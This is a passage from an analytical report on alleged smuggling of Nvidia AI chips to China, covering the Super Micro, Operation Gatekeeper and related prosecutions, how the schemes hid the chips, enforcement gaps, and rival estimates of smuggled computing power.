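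A false statement about the end user gets harder to defend as orders grow, because thousands of servers need a building with a lot of power and cooling. Super Micro's compliance team held up shipments and began audits as Company-1, the unnamed buyer in the Super Micro case, bought more. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. According to Nonproarchive, prosecutors also say Chang helped produce false lease agreements to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. The leases may have settled the immediate question of space, but they also named places that an auditor could visit.

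### The stop in a third country

Sending chips through a third country hides their final destination from the people who handle the export. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with using a front company, ALX Solutions, to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. At least 21 shipments went through Singapore and Malaysia. In what appears to be the same case, EconoTimes reports that the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States. Prosecutors acknowledged that neither destination required a licence at the time.

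Super Micro allegedly sent many of its servers to its own facilities in Taiwan before delivering them to Company-1. The stop in Taiwan would not have looked suspicious, since Super Micro does business there. After delivery, a logistics company allegedly repacked the servers and sent them to China. By then, Super Micro's shipping records showed a completed sale in Southeast Asia.

Some alleged smuggling also started in Taiwan. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung say that nine people illegally sold AI servers to Chinese customers in a scheme involving 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. They allege that 74 of these entered China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors describe a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan as the scheme's "central figure".

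Smuggled chips sometimes need little disguise. In November 2024 an international logistics company collected Hsu's first shipment from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took it to New York, and flew it to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The Wire China found no sign of much difficulty along the way.

His second attempt was in February 2025, when he tried to export the first 32 baseboards of the order supposedly meant for Thailand, this time through Atlanta. The seller had accepted the false end user, but BIS agents intercepted and detained the shipment.

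### "SANDKYAN" adapters

After the Atlanta seizure, the group began to disguise the chips as well as the customer. It sent them to warehouses around New York City, where workers allegedly covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels reading "SANDKYAN", which the Department of Justice calls a fake company. Gong allegedly directed the work through a Chinese-language group chat with 20 to 30 members. Investigators found five shipments relabeled this way.

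Prosecutors say that the group then declared the chips as "adapters" on the export papers and sent them to Canada, probably on their way to China. The label helped make the declaration believable, since a customs officer who opened a box of "adapters" and saw Nvidia's name would have had reason to look further. Hsu's first baseboards had cost $180,000 each, far more than an adapter would, but a plain box with a dull description would not make the price or the real product obvious.

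The unmarked boxes that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case were a simpler disguise. They would have hidden the servers from view in transit, but they had no false description of the contents to mislead a customs officer.

The New York operation failed because investigators learned about the warehouse. In early May 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia chips in New Jersey that were going to China. Two days later, BIS sent an undercover agent to talk to the workers, and soon afterwards agents quietly removed all the chips. The Wire China says it is unclear who tipped off the agents, but Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, believes that someone reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart". Relabelling pallets of chips requires many people, any of whom could become a witness.

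The group apparently thought thieves had taken the chips. A person connected to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return, but wanted a team to inspect them first. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company, allegedly organised the inspectors and agreed to tell them not to say the goods were going to China.

On 27 May, while federal investigators watched on surveillance cameras, the inspectors opened the SANDKYAN boxes and compared the contents with photographs showing Nvidia labels. This was strong evidence that the people trying to recover the "adapters" knew what the boxes really contained. Someone then wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. BIS agents detained the chips when three trucks came for them the next day. Prosecutors say Yuan also discussed what false story his company could tell to get detained equipment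 released.

### Where the money came from

In the ALX case, the payments for the goods came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, although the export papers named other businesses as the end users. This mismatch is a serious warning sign, but it does not prove smuggling by itself, because in 2025 a Chinese customer could lawfully have paid in advance to rent chips in Malaysia. If the money came from the buyer's Chinese parent company, however, the sale would still have needed a licence.

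Prosecutors also traced $3.89 million in wire transfers from China in the Janford case. Hsu and Hao Global received over $50 million that originated in China, some of it through intermediaries in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

One pair of payments links the real customer to the purchase. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. Lenovo was dealing with a front company in Houston, so checking who had paid the deposit would not have led it to Hong Kong, but an investigator with Hao Global's bank records could see both payments.

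On paper, a single person owned Fortune Global, but The Wire China concluded from website registration data and another company's filings that Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, controlled it. Investigators could therefore follow the bank trail to Hong Kong without learning who was behind the company there.

### Replica servers for the auditors

Smugglers also have to get past inspections after the chips are delivered. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team checked whether Company-1 still had the servers it had bought, and recorded 2,107 of them. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the team saw non-working replicas in a warehouse Company-1 had rented.

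Prosecutors also say that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits. According to EconoTimes, the indictment describes one auditor as away and staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. If so, the audit depended partly on people who were too close to the companies they were checking. It also relied on counting objects, which did not reveal that the replicas could not run a program.

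Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared that December for a US Commerce Department inspection. On 18 December, the day before the visit, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers, according to the indictment. An inspector could have used the serial numbers to match the machines in the warehouse with Super Micro's sales records. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

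Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. EconoTimes has since reported that a plea agreement dated 12 November requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. This requirement was not public at the time of the plea. Prosecutors could therefore call Sun, who appears in the recording, to explain it.

In his prepared text for the hearing, Moolenaar wrongly said that Liaw used the hair dryer. The Department of Justice says Sun and a broker used it on both the boxes and the replicas. The New York version of the department's announcement includes stills from the recording with Sun and the broker circled in white.

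*Super Micro exec arrested for inappropriate hairdryer use*, an article on the technology news site The Stack, made a similar mistake by blaming the executive in its headline, though its text blamed "staff". The confusion is understandable, because the government charged all three men together and wrote that "the defendants" had staged the replicas. But Moolenaar's version gave Liaw, who denies the charges, a hands-on role that prosecutors had not described. They accuse him of directing Company-1's orders and helping to conceal where the servers went, which is more serious than peeling off labels.

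### Why third-country routes persist

The US government knew about the risk of diversion long before it required licences for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in November 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered such sales, but the government never enforced it, so suppliers could keep sending the most advanced chips to Kuala Lumpur without applying to BIS for a licence. Without an application to review, officials usually could not question the end user before the chips left.

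There were commercial reasons to leave the routes open. Southeast Asia has many legitimate data centres, and Nvidia wanted their business. A licence requirement delays honest buyers as well as smugglers, and an honest buyer's order can look much like a front company's. Before November, Chinese companies could also rent chips in the region, so even strong evidence of a Chinese customer did not show that the servers would leave it.

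The first check therefore fell mainly to sellers, resellers and shipping companies. BIS requires exporters to trace end users and has published warning signs for resellers and distributors. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a study by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, finds that gaps in enforcement remain and calls for stronger checks on intermediaries. The House Select Committee on China calls enforcement "largely reactive", since investigators often start only after someone has relabelled or rerouted the goods. They then have to reconstruct the route from records in several countries, with help from local authorities.

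Chips found in China are also hard to trace back to their source. C4ADS examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found restricted Nvidia chips inside large orders covering many products and suppliers. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals. In one contract, a state-owned research institute obtained four A100 chips for a communications management platform. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026. The contracts show that restricted chips were for sale in China, but not how they got there. A100s could have entered lawfully before October 2022, so they may have been old stock.

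Smugglers can also change routes faster than governments change rules. The Gatekeeper group first flew chips through Singapore, then tried Atlanta, and then relabelled chips near New York and sent them to Canada, all within about six months. Grunewald thinks many smugglers are opportunists with an ordinary trading company who discover that reselling GPUs is very profitable. If he is right, closing one network leaves many other people with the contacts and paperwork to smuggle chips.

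The new rule should still help. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported its release on 16 November, the day President Trump left on a trip that included China. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies to exports to the five newly covered countries and to transfers of the chips within them. A Thai company that buys servers may therefore also need permission to resell them to another Thai company. BIS can now ask about the end user before the chips leave, when refusing a licence is much easier than tracking down a missing server.

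But the rule exempts qualifying users with headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. That is reasonable for American cloud companies with data centres in Malaysia. It also means BIS still has to rely on someone checking that the American company is real and will use the chips. Hao Global, in Houston, and Janford Realtor, in Tampa, could both take delivery of chips in the United States. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but that the Gatekeeper chips went directly through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active. He asked how many more schemes like it there were.

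## Other smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026

At the hearing, Moolenaar said the Trump administration had "disrupted multiple smuggling rings" over the past year. In a report released that morning, the House Select Committee on China listed the Super Micro prosecution and five other cases. Alperovitch's written testimony described the Super Micro case, two of the other five, and the case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who took documents rather than chips.

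American authorities brought four of the five cases. Police in Singapore made the arrests in the other, in February 2025, fourteen months before the hearing. The four American cases justify the word "multiple", but "disrupted" fits some better than others. The ALX Solutions defendants had allegedly sent at least 21 shipments before their arrest, while the people accused of using Thai front companies seem never to have received a server.

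The table covers the five cases and two that prosecutors brought after the hearing. Everything in it is an allegation except what Alan Hao Hsu and his company admitted.

| Case and date | Defendants | What they bought or tried to buy | What reached China | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Three of nine people arrested | Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips | Amount not stated | Facing fraud charges, March 2025 |
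| ALX Solutions, California, August 2025 | Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Tens of millions of dollars' worth | Charged; Geng released on bond |
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and one other | 400 A100s and 50 H200s | 400 A100s | Charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas, December 2025 | Alan Hao Hsu, his company Hao Global, Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan | More than 7,000 H100s and H200s, about $160 million | At least one shipment, $10.8 million | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; trial of Gong and Yuan postponed, June 2026 |
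| Thai front companies, March 2026 | Zheng, Kelly, Tommy Shad English | 750 servers, $170 million | Apparently none | Charged; decision on an indictment due by June 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan, August 2026 | Nine people | 130 servers with B300s | 74 servers | Indicted |
| Earthmade Computer, California, October 2026 | Greg Lui | Servers worth more than $300 million | More than $300 million' worth | Indicted and arrested |

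Some of these entries, including those on the ALX and Janford defendants, may be out of date. In December, EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American cases and reported guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but it did not say which cases the judgments or the ruling came from.

### The Singapore, ALX and Janford cases

Singapore charged three men with defrauding Dell and Super Micro, which is a different offence from breaking American export controls. A court could convict the men of lying to the manufacturers without deciding where the servers ended up, so a conviction might not confirm the committee's claim that the servers went to China.

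In the ALX case, the Justice Department accused Geng and Yang, both 28 and living near Los Angeles, of violating the Export Control Reform Act. The authorities arrested them on a criminal complaint, a sworn statement from an investigator. A complaint is enough for an arrest, but prosecutors normally need a grand jury's indictment to try a serious federal case.

The four Janford defendants all lived in the United States. Two are American citizens and two are Chinese nationals, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They face charges of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, smuggling and money laundering. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the group exported 400 A100 chips and that agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s.

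Janford was a small operation that added almost nothing to China's total processing power. An A100 has about a third of the processing power of an H100, so 400 of them equal about 130 H100s. Nvidia makes the equivalent in three minutes, based on Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. The $3.89 million that prosecutors cite is what the defendants received from China, which may differ from the value of the chips.

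### Operation Gatekeeper

The $160 million figure in Operation Gatekeeper is mostly the value of chips that never reached China. According to The Wire China, it is roughly what Hsu initially agreed to pay Lenovo for more than 7,000 chips.

Hsu's first order, worth $10.8 million and containing up to 480 chips, reached Hong Kong, but agents detained the first part of the next one in Atlanta. By December 2025 the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. According to Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that reposted a Houston television report, the authorities kept roughly $100 million worth of other chips from leaving the country. If that is right, no more than about $60 million worth got out, and the true amount may be much closer to $10.8 million because the seized chips must also be subtracted from the total.

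The amount is harder to determine because prosecutors have not said how many chips were shipped to Canada relabelled as "adapters". Not all the chips came from Hsu, since a vendor in Massachusetts also sent pallets to the New Jersey warehouse twice.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025. Nicholas Ganjei, the chief federal prosecutor in Houston, called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case, KEDT (2025) reported. According to Covering Katy News, a local outlet, Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison for smuggling and agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could shorten the sentence. The court had scheduled the sentencing for 18 February 2026.

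Gong and Yuan deny the charges. Gong, a former IBM engineer whose New York company maintains computers for internet cafes and karaoke businesses, faces up to 10 years in prison if convicted of conspiring to smuggle goods. Yuan faces up to 20 years if convicted of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act.

The Department of Justice attributed the $160 million to "Hsu and others", though some accounts attribute all of it to Gong and Yuan. The department said that Gong and Yuan had "independently conspired" with employees of two companies, one in Hong Kong and one in mainland China. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) accuses Gong of offences from November 2023, and *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) gives the same starting date for Yuan. Hsu's admitted conduct began almost a year later. Gong and Yuan may have handled chips worth much less than $160 million, or chips not included in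 that figure.

Their trial was due to begin on 15 June 2026, but President Trump's policy complicated it. Hours after the Justice Department announced the case, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Lawyers for one defendant argued that records of the president's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material and indicated that refusing would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

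Prosecutors answered that nobody had a licence to send these chips to China at the time of the alleged scheme. Theirs is the better legal argument, because a December 2025 decision to allow some sales cannot license a shipment from the previous spring, and the new policy still requires a licence. But jurors might wonder how dangerous the chips could be if the president was willing to allow their sale. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, said the government was "sending mixed messages" about the importance of the controls.

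Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that Hoyt withdrew the demand on 15 June in the same order that delayed the trial. The withdrawal removed the immediate risk of a dismissal. The judge's office had said earlier that there was no new trial date.

### The order for 750 servers

In the case from March 2026, prosecutors say that a Chinese national and two American citizens tried to order 750 servers from a Californian manufacturer through front companies in Thailand. No chips appear to have been smuggled. The order was worth $170 million, or about $227,000 a server. If each server held eight AI chips, a common design, the order was for about 6,000 chips.

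The evidence includes messages between Kelly and Zheng. Fortune (2026) reports that after Kelly sent Zheng text that referred to China, Zheng allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", and warned that it would attract the US government's attention. Kelly answered that they had already shared the details with other people. Zheng allegedly said that they were only talking and that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

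Zheng was wrong about the law, because messages like these can be some of the best evidence of a conspiracy, even if no server left California. As of May, the government had until June to decide whether to bring formal charges.

This is one of the clearest examples of the authorities stopping a scheme before it could help China. The order for 750 servers is a poor measure of how many chips smugglers obtain, because they may never receive what they order. The committee listed the order alongside completed shipments as evidence of the "increased scale" of smuggling.

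### What changed after the hearing

In the largest new American case, the shipments allegedly took place well before the hearing. Federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, a 38-year-old from San Gabriel, California, on 1 October 2026. The three-count indictment accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). One count is conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act.

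CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) reports that Lui allegedly bought the servers through a company called Earthmade Computer and sent them without licences in 2023 and 2024. Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026) reports that they went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Dennis adds that prosecutors traced $176 million in wire payments.

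If the charges are accurate, Lui got more hardware into China than the ALX, Janford and Gatekeeper defendants combined. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI also alleged that Lui had sold the technology to "the Chinese government". That claim is unusually specific, since the other cases mostly describe private buyers, brokers and logistics companies, though Moolenaar said smugglers "sought to arm China". No other official quoted in the announcement named the government as the customer, so it would be unwise to rely on Rozhavsky's claim until prosecutors produce evidence for it.

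The Keelung case, in Taiwan, is smaller but involves newer chips. If the 74 servers that allegedly entered China held eight B300s each, they contained about 600 chips. As in Singapore, a foreign government brought the charges.

One of Alperovitch's examples has become weaker. In January a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, and the committee called it the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August a federal judge acquitted him of the espionage charges but upheld the theft convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that he intended to work with the Chinese government. Prosecutors can appeal but would have to meet a demanding standard, according to The Next Web's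 *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

The ruling is a reason not to assume, in the smuggling cases, that everyone who sends technology to China is working for the Chinese state.

### Who the defendants are

The cases share false paperwork and routes through Southeast Asia, and most of the defendants are middlemen who worked as brokers, owned small businesses or ran shell companies. Prosecutors in the American cases have not charged any Chinese AI company or anyone identified as the final user of the chips, so a successful prosecution removes a supplier but leaves the customer free to find another.

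Gatekeeper shows this most clearly. While the group was trying to recover its missing chips, Yuan allegedly discussed them in a chat with two senior employees of the parent company in Beijing and three representatives of the Hong Kong buyer and a related Shenzhen company. Prosecutors had not charged any of the five when The Wire China described the chat. They are presumably in China or Hong Kong, where American authorities cannot arrest them.

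The cases also involve little technical skill. A smuggler needs money, a plausible company and someone to ship the goods. The alleged insiders at Super Micro and Nvidia are an exception. Such insiders seem to matter most when orders are large enough to make a manufacturer suspicious.

### More smuggling or more enforcement

The cases do not follow the pattern the committee described, of violations "growing larger, more sophisticated, and more brazen with each successive case". Janford came after ALX and involved much less money. The attempt to order 750 servers became public days after the Super Micro indictment and was much smaller than that case. Lui's case came last, although the alleged shipments were among the earliest.

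Arrest dates are a better guide to when investigators acted than to when smuggling took place. Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024, Hsu's ended in May 2025, and Super Micro's unnamed customer made its purchases in 2024 and 2025. Much of this activity therefore happened at around the same time, before most of the cases were public. Smuggling had been going on for at least two years by the second half of 2025, when a count of arrests alone would suggest it took off.

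Enforcement clearly increased. If Ganjei is right, prosecutors did not win a conviction for diverting AI chips until three years after the controls began. In the following year they brought the Janford, Gatekeeper, Super Micro, Thai and Earthmade cases. The Trump administration can fairly take credit for these charges, though some of the investigations may have begun before it took office.

Smuggling may have increased as well, since Nvidia was making far more chips and Chinese demand was strong. But two big cases, Lui's and Super Micro's, are too few to establish a trend, and investigators may have become better at finding large shipments.

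### How much the cases add up to

Dennis adds the figures in four cases and gets about $974 million in "diverted" chips and servers: $510 million for Super Micro, $300 million for Lui, $160 million for Gatekeeper and $3.89 million for Janford. Dennis notes that these figures measure different things. The Gatekeeper sum includes chips that agents stopped, while the Janford sum is money received.

The hardware that the US government says reached China totals roughly $850 million to $950 million, after removing the stopped Gatekeeper chips and adding ALX. The Super Micro and Lui cases account for about nine tenths of that. The total leaves out the Singaporean and Taiwanese cases, which have no comparable figure, and nearly $2 billion in other Super Micro servers whose destination prosecutors have not specified.

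Few of these allegations have been proven. Hsu has admitted to smuggling, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the contractor in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty in October. The $300 million allegation against Lui is still unproven.

Hsu agreed to pay about $23,000 a chip. At $25,000 a chip, $900 million would buy 36,000 chips. The number could be lower, since servers have other expensive parts and Blackwell chips cost more than H100s. Moolenaar told the committee that estimates of China's illegally obtained chips ranged from "tens of thousands" to "several hundred thousand". If the total were 300,000, the cases would account for about 12 percent. Even if all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went to China, the share would be less than 40 percent.

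The low end of Moolenaar's range, 40,000 chips, is hard to reconcile with the charges. If that were the total, investigators would have found nearly all the smuggled chips, which would be extraordinary for any kind of smuggling. Either the total is well above 40,000 or prosecutors have overstated how many chips reached China. Some of the low estimates may also cover a single year, while the cases run from 2023 to 2025.

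The cases support Moolenaar's description of smuggling as "pervasive" if he meant that it occurs in many places and does not depend on one network. Apparently unrelated groups worked from Los Angeles, Tampa, Houston, Singapore and Taiwan, and some of them had few resources.

The cases cannot show that smuggling is "pervasive" if that means a large part of the trade in AI chips is illegal. There were only seven besides Super Micro in about 20 months, and prosecutors choose which cases to bring, so the cases are not a representative sample of all sales. Lennart Heim, the independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that some smuggling will always happen and that eliminating it would not be worth the cost. On that view, finding several smuggling rings is unsurprising. It is more useful to know that two of the alleged schemes each moved servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that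 Lui was arrested about two years after the last alleged shipments.

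## How many chips have been smuggled, and who uses them

Moolenaar did not name a source for his range of "tens of thousands" to "several hundred thousand" smuggled chips, but it closely matches an estimate published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The CNAS estimate covered only 2024, which helps explain why its low end is hard to reconcile with court cases that run into 2025. Two later estimates cover both years, and their central figures are three to five times as high.

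### The estimate behind Moolenaar's range

Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their best guess for 2023, in CNAS (2023), was hundreds of chips, or perhaps a few thousand.

Nobody has a record of every smuggled chip, so Grunewald and Fist built a model from press reports. Its main part multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found about 70 sellers advertising restricted Nvidia chips online in 2024 and had confirmed 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number of sellers was between 38 and 150, and that the average seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

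They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks random values from such ranges and records the spread of the results. The middle values of the two ranges are roughly 75 sellers and 130 chips a month per seller, which gives almost 120,000 chips a year. Most of the 140,000 median therefore comes from these two assumptions.

The rest comes from a second route, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts. The model allows for one to ten of these companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 percent of them to China. Grunewald and Fist thought there was about a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using both routes on a large scale in 2024. The Super Micro indictment suggests their estimate was too low, since prosecutors say a single Southeast Asian buyer was ordering servers for China that year.

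The weakest assumption is the number of chips per seller. The news reports suggested an average of about 200 a year, the bottom of the model's range. With 75 sellers, that would be only 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist allowed for many more because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the biggest smugglers may not advertise. That is reasonable, but it means a few large orders account for much of the difference between 15,000 chips and 140,000.

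They also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though only some sellers gave a figure and some listings were probably fake.

### Counting in H100s

A new B200 has about eight times the processing power of an old A100, so a chip count alone doesn't measure total computing power. Researchers often convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. An A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, an H200 as 1 and a B200 as about 2.5.

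The conversion works best for training and can be misleading for inference. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as only 0.15 of an H100. But it exchanges data with its memory so quickly that it is arguably better than an H100 for answering users' questions, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. ChinaTalk also questions how well smuggled chips work in large clusters, because Nvidia would not repair them.

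Smugglers began to get Blackwell chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds that year, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their combined processing power tripled.

### The 2026 estimates

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 17,000 to 780,000 |
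| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 466,000 chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk used the CNAS median for 2024, treated those chips as H100s, and ran its own simulation for 2025. The simulation's median was 240,000 H100-equivalents before news of the Super Micro indictment broke and 312,000 afterwards, an increase of 30 percent. Another indictment could easily change the estimate again.

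Epoch AI published its estimate of the number of smuggled chips on 29 April 2026, thirteen days after the hearing. It counted chips both as they left the legal supply chain and as they were offered for sale in China.

For the first count, Epoch AI added up the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of that processing power. Nvidia inspectors found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean operator, had about 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported.

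Epoch AI then assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips, went to China. It subtracted about another 20 percent for inaccurate reports. With the middle of each range, about 150,000 H100-equivalents remain. Epoch AI also assumed that investigators and journalists had found only about a quarter of all smuggling, which raises the total to roughly 600,000. Its full simulation gave a median of 530,000.

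The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little direct evidence. Epoch AI based its rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If the rate is 80 percent, most of the smuggling is already public, but if it is 10 percent, the known cases are a small sample of a trade that may exceed every legal source of chips inside China.

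The second count, which resembles the CNAS model, gave about 700,000. Sellers are fairly easy to find because reselling restricted chips is not illegal in China. Epoch AI also used a *Financial Times* report that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking H20 sales.

The two counts roughly agree, but they are not fully independent. Three brokers appear in both, and some of the chips the *Financial Times* found on sale may be the Super Micro ones. Averaging the two also made the final range narrower than the range from either count. The agreement between the three estimates is even weaker evidence, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from the CNAS model, so all three could be wrong in the same direction.

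Epoch AI also says, citing Alan Hao Hsu's plea deal in the Gatekeeper case, that 1,776 of his company's chips are believed to have reached China. At the $23,000 a chip that Hsu agreed to pay, they would be worth about $41 million, well above the $10.8 million first shipment but about a quarter of the $160 million that prosecutors cite.

Neither the US government nor Nvidia has publicly given Congress a better number. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang admitted after 11 hours of questioning that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Senators then pressed him on how many had gone to Megaspeed but, as McGuire notes, did not get a figure.

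### From dollars to chips

Prosecutors describe most of the large cases in dollars, so estimating the number of chips requires assuming a price. The March 2026 case about front companies in Thailand gives a price of about $227,000 per server. With eight chips in each server, that is about $28,300 per chip, including a share of the cost of the server's other parts.

At that price, the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China in spring 2025 would contain about 18,000 chips. All $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases would contain about 88,000. This assumes that:

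- every server held eight chips
- Company-1 paid about the same price as the buyers in the Thai case
- all the money went on AI servers, not on spare parts or other equipment
- for the larger sum, every server reached China

The price is the least certain of these, because the indictment includes B200s, which cost more than H100s and H200s. The table shows the effect of using different prices. The middle row uses Epoch AI's estimate that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. The last row uses the price of the B200 cabinets planned for ByteDance in Malaysia.

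| Assumed chips | Price per chip | $510 million | $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100s and H200s | $28,300 | 18,000 chips (18,000 H100-equivalents) | 88,000 chips (88,000 H100-equivalents) |
| Half B200s | $31,250 | 16,000 chips (29,000 H100-equivalents) | 80,000 chips (140,000 H100-equivalents) |
| All B200s | $69,400 | 7,300 chips (18,000 H100-equivalents) | 36,000 chips (90,000 H100-equivalents) |

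More expensive Blackwell servers can reduce the number of chips by more than half, but they hardly change the total processing power because each chip is much more powerful. H100-equivalents are therefore a more relevant measure of what China gained, and they are less sensitive to price.

The middle row is probably the most realistic, since Company-1 bought a mix of chips and the Malaysian price includes more equipment than an ordinary server needs. Epoch AI quotes the indictment as alleging that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. If that means at least half of the $2.5 billion, the scheme gave Chinese customers between 70,000 and 140,000 H100-equivalents. Those shipments would also be larger than Seagate's sales to Huawei, which supports Moolenaar's description of the case as the largest export control violation, at least by value.

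### Which route supplies more

ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China had from each source, counting chips in China and chips that Chinese companies could use abroad:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented or used abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
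| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

On these figures, the legal routes to American chips supplied about three times as much as smuggling, mainly because of data centres abroad. With Epoch AI's higher median estimate for smuggling, the legal routes still supplied more than twice as much. Smuggling exceeds the legal routes only near the top of Epoch AI's range.

The figure for computing abroad is the least certain in the table. ChinaTalk had to guess at the size of many data centres, especially one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The heavy traffic during training stays inside the data centre, so ChinaTalk also seems wrong to think that the delay in sending data between countries would stop Chinese companies from using this computing power for large-scale training.

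Among chips that physically entered China, however, smuggling and legal imports supplied almost the same amount, and the smuggled chips were generally better. Almost half of the processing power from legal imports came from about 1.5 million H20s, and most of the rest came from chips Nvidia sold before October 2023.

The 400,000 licensed H200s that the committee expected would have added as many H100-equivalents, nearly matching ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Only tens of thousands seem to have arrived by December 2026. Smugglers would have matched that if they kept up a fifth of their estimated 2025 pace. But nobody has published a good estimate of smuggling in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the recent prosecutions may have reduced it.

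The 36,000 B200s planned for Malaysia would provide about 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is within the range for the Super Micro case, so one alleged smuggling scheme may have supplied as much computing power as one of the largest known rental deals.

Some of the computing power counted as Chinese also depended on deception. Grunewald and Fist estimate that Huawei got enough chiplets from TSMC through Sophgo to make at least 750,000 Ascend 910C processors. ChinaTalk counts only 650,000 910Cs in total. Getting parts from a foundry under a false name may therefore have helped China as much as smuggling finished chips did.

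In November 2026, Grunewald estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together provided almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures put the share at 52 percent. But smuggling and remote access need different remedies, and remote access, the larger source, was generally legal until November 2026.

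### DeepSeek's Blackwell chips

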